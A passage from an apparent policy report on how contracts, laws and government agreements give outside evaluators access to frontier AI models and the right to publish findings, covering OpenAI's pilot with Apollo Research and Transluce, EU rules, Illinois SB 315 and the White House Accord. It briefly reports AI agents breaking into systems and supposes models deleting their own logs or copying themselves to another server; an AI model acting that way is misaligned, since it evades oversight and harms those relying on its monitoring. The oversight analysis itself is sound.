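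The parties could agree in advance on a much larger payment. But courts in many countries refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment rather than an estimate of loss, and it is hard to estimate what an unpublished finding was worth. A lawsuit may also take so long, two years for example, that nobody still uses the model when the evaluator wins the right to publish a warning about it.

In disputes over publication, the better remedy is permission to publish. Under the example clause, the evaluator's duty to keep the passage confidential ends if the developer ignores the process. The evaluator can then publish without suing, and a developer that still objects has to go to court and explain why. This doesn't work for disputes over access, because an evaluator can't grant itself access. In those disputes, the contract has to rely on the arbitrator's order, extra time and the right to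 report the refusal.

#### Keeping the right to report danger

Contracts also need a whistleblowing exception, because confidentiality terms are often broad enough to cover evidence of a crime. Koch describes several break-ins by OpenAI's agents that the public learned of only after the Hugging Face attack, including one involving a German-language wiki. According to Koch, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. An embedded evaluator studying something else might come across records of such a break-in and fear that reporting it would breach the agreement.

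An evaluator's staff don't work for the developer, so policies and laws that protect the developer's employees may not protect them. The example clause therefore covers "anyone." A developer is more likely to accept the clause because it allows reports to public authorities but not to journalists. An engineer who hasn't signed the access agreement may be unable to enforce its sentence about employees, so the developer should put the same promise in its staff policies.

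### The September pledge and the November terms

OpenAI's two public commitments of 2026 show that a promise can narrow when it becomes binding. The table compares Altman's September 12 pledge with what is known of the November agreements.

| | September pledge | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A post on X | Agreements with four evaluators |
| Length | "Ongoing," according to Korbak and colleagues | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
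| Models and records | "Employee-like access" | A selection; OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets more |
| Conversations with staff | "Employee-like access" | For Apollo, a list of approved people |
| Internal Slack | "Employee-like access" | None, according to Von Arx |

In response to the November announcement, Korbak wrote that the pledge had been "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." He had lost his job at OpenAI a few weeks earlier, so he may not be impartial. But Transluce, which has good reason to be polite to the company, also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

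OpenAI describes the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which included an agreement by AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge. Mowshowitz also credits the company for voluntarily admitting four credible organizations. The pilot appears to be a real increase in access, but well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says it expects the relationships to deepen, so it could still close the gap.

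Apollo Research's experience shows how little an evaluator can do about such a gap. On September 29, Apollo argued that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access." Seven weeks later it agreed to a pilot with what it calls "scoped rules of access," although it had said the terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes. Signing was still reasonable, because Apollo would have learned nothing otherwise.

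By early December the two sides were arguing in public about what they had agreed. After Alex Meinke of Apollo said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to one part of one model's training, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo." Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, adds that Chen was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment." Nightingale is Von Arx's group, so the memo and the complaints to NPR aren't independent of each other.

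Chen's word "initial" suggests that more access may follow, but OpenAI's November announcement promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints," all in the plural, for the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, the access is narrower than the announcement implied even for that stage. OpenAI could reply that it reserved the right to choose what to show, since "selected" doesn't specify how many models or who selects them. An arbitrator could have ruled on the question within days, before Apollo took the complaint to social media.

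### Templates, auditing standards and licensed verifiers

Apollo accepted terms it considered too weak because one small organization has little leverage over OpenAI. If Apollo refuses, OpenAI can invite another evaluator or none. Several proposals would give evaluators more leverage by making it harder for a developer to get weaker terms from the next evaluator.

The simplest option is a common contract template, similar to the standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues propose. Banks that trade derivatives already use a standard master agreement and put their changes in a separate schedule. AI evaluators could do the same and publish the schedule, so readers could see whether a developer had removed the right to publish without reading the whole contract. A template would also save small evaluators from paying lawyers to draft every clause.

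Even with a template, evaluators can still sign a weakened version. If three insist on the template and a fourth accepts a veto, the developer can hire the fourth. An agreement among evaluators to refuse such terms would be stronger, though they would need advice on competition law, which restricts joint refusals to deal. A template negotiated with developers may also include only the protections that the most reluctant company will accept.

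Auditing standards could give an evaluator a better reason to say no. When a company's managers keep a financial auditor from seeing important records, professional standards require the auditor to qualify its opinion, decline to give one or withdraw. Under a similar rule for AI, if Apollo couldn't examine OpenAI's internal use of its models, it would have to write "no conclusion" beside the claim that the models never attempted subversion there. OpenAI would then get no reassurance from that part of the study, and so would have a reason to grant access. AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under, but disclosure leaves each evaluator to decide how confident to sound.

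Licensing would go further. Current proposals describe an independent verification organization as a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. A public agency or separate institution would decide who qualifies and keep checking that they still do. It could make minimum contract terms a condition of the license, so that an evaluator that signed away its right to publish would lose its status. This would give evaluators a much stronger reason to refuse such terms when negotiating with a developer's lawyers.

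That reply works only if the developer needs a licensed evaluator. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organizations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. But the law doesn't require developers to use these organizations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A developer that dislikes the terms can skip the review, unless another law requires an audit or customers or insurers insist on a review.

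Who chooses the evaluator matters as much as the license does. If developers pick from a list of twenty licensed organizations, they can favor the most lenient, and a longer list makes this easier. Large firms are already entering the field, including the consulting company Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic on an evaluation practice. A firm of that size can survive losing one client, but it may sell many other services to AI companies. The same paper argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, so each significant update would need a new review and another choice of evaluator.

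The paper supports independent verification but warns that "momentum is outpacing design," and that requirements written before the institutions are ready could leave the industry in control of its own oversight. A license would certify little today, since experts haven't agreed on how to test for deception or sabotage. But a licensing body could forbid both publication vetoes and pay that depends on results long before anyone knows how to certify that a model is safe. It could also serve as the outside body that assigns evaluators to developers.

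## What laws, official codes and government agreements require

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States has a law that lets outside researchers study an unreleased AI model and publish their findings without the developer's agreement. Such a law could give evaluators good terms that they can't negotiate themselves. Some instruments grant part of this right. The most generous, an EU law on data from large online platforms, applies to AI only marginally.

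The table counts only protections for outside evaluators, so a rule that protects only the developer's own employees appears as "No".

| Instrument | Status and date | Access for outsiders | Guaranteed publication | Limit on developer's review | Retaliation barred | Study plan required | Funding disclosure required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code, July 2025 | Yes, for evaluators the company selects | Partly, for released models | 30 business days, with exceptions | Yes, for tests of released models | No | No |
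| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law, with powers since August 2, 2026; detailed rules drafted March 2026 | Only for experts the Commission appoints | No | No | No | No | Not in the draft |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Law; delegated act in force since October 29, 2025 | Yes, to data from designated platforms | Researchers must commit to publishing | Platform has no approval step | Partly: only a regulator can end vetted access | Yes | Yes |
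| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026; audits from January 1, 2028 | Only for the auditor the developer hires | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | Developer must publish within 30 days | No | No | Auditors' conflicts of interest |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 1, 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
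| US federal bills | Pending | Nothing in force | Nothing in force | Nothing in force | Nothing in force | Nothing in force | Nothing in force |
| UK AI Security Institute testing | Voluntary agreements | Only for the institute | Institute publishes selected results | No public term | No public term | No public term | No public term |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation testing | Voluntary agreements, latest May 2026 | Only for the government | No public term | No public term | No public term | No public term | No public term |
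| NIST's ARIA agreement | Contract, expires February 1, 2027 | Only for NIST and its contractors | NIST may publish anonymized results | No developer review | No | Research description attached | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, September 29, 2026 | Only for the auditor the company hires | No | No | No | No | No |

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

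Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations," as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. A signatory can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and evaluators must agree to protect commercially confidential information.

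The appendix doesn't give these evaluators a right to publish. Another part of the code requires companies to include any available outside reports in the file they send to the Commission's AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations permit. A developer could therefore satisfy Appendix 3.5 with an access agreement that keeps the findings from the public.

The code's Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, is a stronger rule. Under it, companies give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also publish the criteria for choosing those evaluators. They promise not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, against evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings. This promise covers both protections in the safe harbor that Longpre and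 colleagues proposed in 2024, against lawsuits and against account closures.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

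The deadline of thirty business days is about six weeks, twice the review period in the example clause above. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy sets no deadline, but the code now requires one for evaluators who qualify under Measure 3.5.

The measure covers only models on the market, so it doesn't help an evaluator who finds that an internal-only model deletes its logs. The company picks the evaluators, and a researcher who tests the same model through an ordinary account may not count as one. Evaluators also can't easily enforce the company's promise, because the company makes it in a code that the Commission oversees, not in a contract with them. Under the AI Act, companies that build products on someone else's model have a formal right to complain, but evaluators do not.

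### The Commission's own evaluations

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if a company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

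The Commission published detailed draft rules for these evaluations on March 12, 2026, and the final wording may differ. Uuk (2026) describes the draft in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. The draft lets the Commission demand model weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Altman promised evaluators roughly the same access in September, but under the draft a company can't narrow the Commission's access through contract terms.

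The Commission could also require the company to switch off logging that would let it follow the evaluation. This would hide the test questions from the company, which a sealed study plan can't do. No evaluator has announced a comparable term in a private agreement.

But the experts work for the Commission, so an outside researcher can't use Article 92 to get access to a company. The AI Act also binds the evaluators to confidentiality. According to Uuk, the draft doesn't cover publishing an evaluation's results or how long an evaluation should last. The Institute wants the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, with trade secrets removed.

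The draft's independence rules cover only the previous 12 months and focus on formal links such as ownership and contracts. They leave out research grants and free computing, and the Commission need only take the listed links into account. The draft doesn't require experts to declare their interests, whereas the European Food Safety Authority has its experts declare their investments, jobs, consulting and research funding from the past five years, and publishes the declarations.

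Uuk proposes phasing in those rules because so few people can evaluate these models. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer if they cut current ties and publicly declared any from the past three years. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would disqualify them. From the start, experts would also be barred from joining a developer for a year after the appointment. This is a sensible way to handle the shortage of experts, and the ban on joining a developer addresses job offers that a checklist about present employment misses.

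### The Digital Services Act as a model

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving independent researchers a legal right of access. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. A second law, the delegated act that took effect on October 29, 2025, sets out the procedure for access.

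Researchers don't negotiate with the platform. They apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. To become what the law calls a vetted researcher, an applicant must:

- belong to a research organization, such as a university or a nonprofit that does scientific research;
- be independent of commercial interests;
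- disclose who funds the research;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- explain why the research needs the data, and for how long;
- use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time after the research ends.

If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose another way to give access or other data that would serve the research, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. The delegated act adds a mediation procedure for disputes that remain.

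Only the coordinator can formally end a vetted researcher's access. It does so if it finds that the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it must hear from the researcher first. A platform that dislikes a paper can report a suspected breach but cannot cancel the access.

These rules would have changed the dispute between Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which Apollo could only complain in public. If a regulator had approved Apollo's four claims and the records needed to test them, OpenAI could have objected that some training data was too sensitive, but it would have had to offer a substitute, such as a sample or a supervised reading room. The regulator would then have decided whether the substitute was enough.

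The publication rule places a duty on researchers but doesn't explicitly give them a matching right against the platform. In practice it comes close to doing so, because the law gives the platform no chance to approve the text, and a veto would prevent researchers from keeping the commitment they made to get access. Confidentiality conditions still apply, so researchers can't publish trade secrets as part of their results.

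Like a registered plan, the application also fixes the purpose, the data and the timetable before the researcher sees any of the data, and the coordinator publishes an overview of each approved request. But researchers don't have to state a hypothesis, a stopping rule or a scoring method, so they could still run twenty analyses and report only the most striking. They disclose their funding to the regulator in the application, but readers of the eventual paper may have to rely on the journal for that information.

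Article 40 also has a simpler route to data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers at nonprofits can use it without a university position or formal vetting, though they must still be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. X's terms of service had barred eligible researchers from collecting the data with automated tools.

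#### Which AI services it covers

The act covers AI features that are part of a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its service. A researcher studying how Grok spreads false claims on X could therefore apply for data by framing this as a systemic risk.

It is less clear whether the research duties apply to a stand-alone chatbot. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still considering whether to designate the search function. That designation might not cover ChatGPT's other functions.

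Designation also wouldn't give embedded evaluators access to the parts of a developer they want to see. Article 40 concerns data that a service holds, such as what it recommended to users and how often. It gives no right to interview an engineer, attack a monitoring system or question an unreleased model. Because an unreleased model has no users, it creates few of the risks that the act lets researchers study.

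The procedure is also slow. The coordinator has up to 80 working days (about 16 weeks) to decide on an application, while Transluce's whole pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks. A version for AI developers would need either a much faster decision or standing approval for evaluators the regulator had already checked.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in early July 2026. The audit rule applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) details the terms.

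From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but can't make any payment depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer may impose confidentiality obligations, make the auditor work on its premises, and restrict copying and note-taking.

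The auditor's report must describe its methods, name the people involved and list their conflicts of interest. It must also explain any material departure from the act and recommend improvements. These legally binding requirements are close to what evaluators have asked for in AEF-1, their own standard.

The Illinois law does much less to inform the public. The auditor delivers the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions." The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so an investigator could presumably demand it later. But the public may not be able to get more from the state, because the law exempts some related information from Illinois's freedom of information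 act, according to LegiScan.

The audit also covers only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which largely depends on whether it followed its own safety framework. Suppose a model deletes entries from its own log every day. The auditor would have something to report if the developer promised in its framework to detect such behavior, but could find full compliance if the framework never mentions logs.

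Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The smallest developer the audit rule covers has annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, so even for that developer the maximum first penalty is less than a day's revenue. An auditor can't sue under the act if a developer obstructs its work. The act's protections against retaliation cover employees responsible for managing serious risks, but not auditors.

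A developer can also comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois requirements if the Illinois agency decides that it is substantially equivalent. A federal standard with weaker publication terms could then replace the Illinois ones, depending on how strictly the agency reads "equivalent."

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a developer can meet that duty by describing very little. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed the provision before passing the bill. California's newer SB 813 designates verification organizations, but developers need not use them. None of these laws gives an outside evaluator a right to access if a developer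 refuses it.

The U.S. Congress hasn't passed a law protecting the independence of outside AI researchers. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would create federal oversight of the most advanced AI, and its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation." An older Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models before release, which would give access to a government program more than to independent researchers. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

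### Government testing agreements

Governments also get access to AI models by agreement. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that month.

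In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before a release. But the White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't use the framework to judge how demanding the tests are.

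The UK's AI Security Institute works on similar terms. No British statute requires developers to hand over models for testing. In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute said that it wasn't a regulator and wouldn't declare any system safe. It planned to publish selected results but withhold proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. The institute can warn ministers about what it withholds from the public, with more authority than METR or Transluce would have.

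Neither country's full agreements for these tests appear to be public. But NIST has published the contract for a smaller program, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in which companies and other groups submit chatbots for testing. This contract, the *Data Transfer Agreement*, shows how a public body writes such terms when it wants to keep control of the results.

The contract classes the developer's software and passwords as proprietary, but the chatbot's replies as "Non-Proprietary Data." NIST may publish those replies, the logs of conversations, the assessors' scores and its own analysis, all in anonymized form and "at NIST's discretion." The developer has no right to see a draft or ask for redactions. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 contract counted the outputs of non-public models as confidential. How a contract classifies a model's outputs can therefore determine who controls publication.

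Either side can end the ARIA agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so a developer that expects bad results can leave. NIST would still keep the right to use the replies it has already collected. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 40 of its first 1,000 conversations and the developer withdraws the next day, NIST can still publish those 40, though it loses whatever it would have learned from the next 1,000. Private evaluators could ask for the same term. It protects completed work better than a ban on retaliation, because they would have to prove retaliation to enforce the ban.

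The agreement is a limited precedent. The program's chatbots handle tasks such as planning meals and discussing television shows without spoilers, so developers have little to fear from publication. Under the contract, ARIA is exploratory research, not oversight or certification. Anonymizing the results may also keep readers from learning whose chatbot gave the dangerous advice, since the contract leaves it to the developer to identify its own outputs in NIST's publications.

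### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts. Companies agree to set up internal controls on their most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

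The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding," and its text says only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could sign an engagement letter on December 30, meet the hiring deadline, and have no assessment to show a year later.

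The accord also doesn't specify who can be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from a requirement for accredited assessors, but the criticism is right, because a company that helped design a developer's controls could later audit and approve them.

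### Why a duty to hire an auditor doesn't let the auditor publish

A law that requires a developer to hire an auditor places a duty on the developer, but the auditor's own rights come mostly from its contract with the developer. Unless the law or that contract provides otherwise, the auditor owes its report to the developer, as its client, and must keep the developer's information confidential.

In financial auditing, too, the duty to publish is separate from the duty to hire an auditor. A listed company must publish the auditor's opinion, as signed, alongside its accounts, so investors can read the auditor's exact words. The auditor has no general right to write an article about what it saw in the company's files.

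SB 315 has a publication rule, but a looser one. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will review every alarm from its monitoring system within a day. The auditor finds that they reviewed 60% on time, and that one alarm they missed concerned a model copying itself to another server. It delivers the report on March 1, 2028. On March 31 the developer publishes this summary:

> The auditor found that we substantially complied with the act. It identified one deviation in how we handle alerts and made recommendations, which we have adopted.

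The developer omits the 60% figure and the description of the alarm from the published report, saying that attackers could learn how the monitoring works. The auditor may think that the figure wouldn't help an attacker and that readers need it. But if the auditor signed an ordinary confidentiality agreement, it can't publish the figure, and it can't sue under the act to make the developer publish it. The attorney general could challenge the redaction, but has received the same redacted copy and may not know what to ask about.

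The developer's contract with the auditor could close this gap without any change in the law. It would need to let the auditor publish its own summary, say publicly when a redaction removed something important, and send the full report to the attorney general. These terms would matter even more under the accord, because the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board and none of the accord's four commitments mentions the public.

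Auditors may be in an unusually good position to ask for such terms this month, because six of the largest AI companies have promised to hire an auditor by December 31 and few organizations know how to assess their models. But the accord doesn't define who qualifies, so a developer that finds METR's or Apollo's conditions too demanding can hire a consulting firm that sets none.
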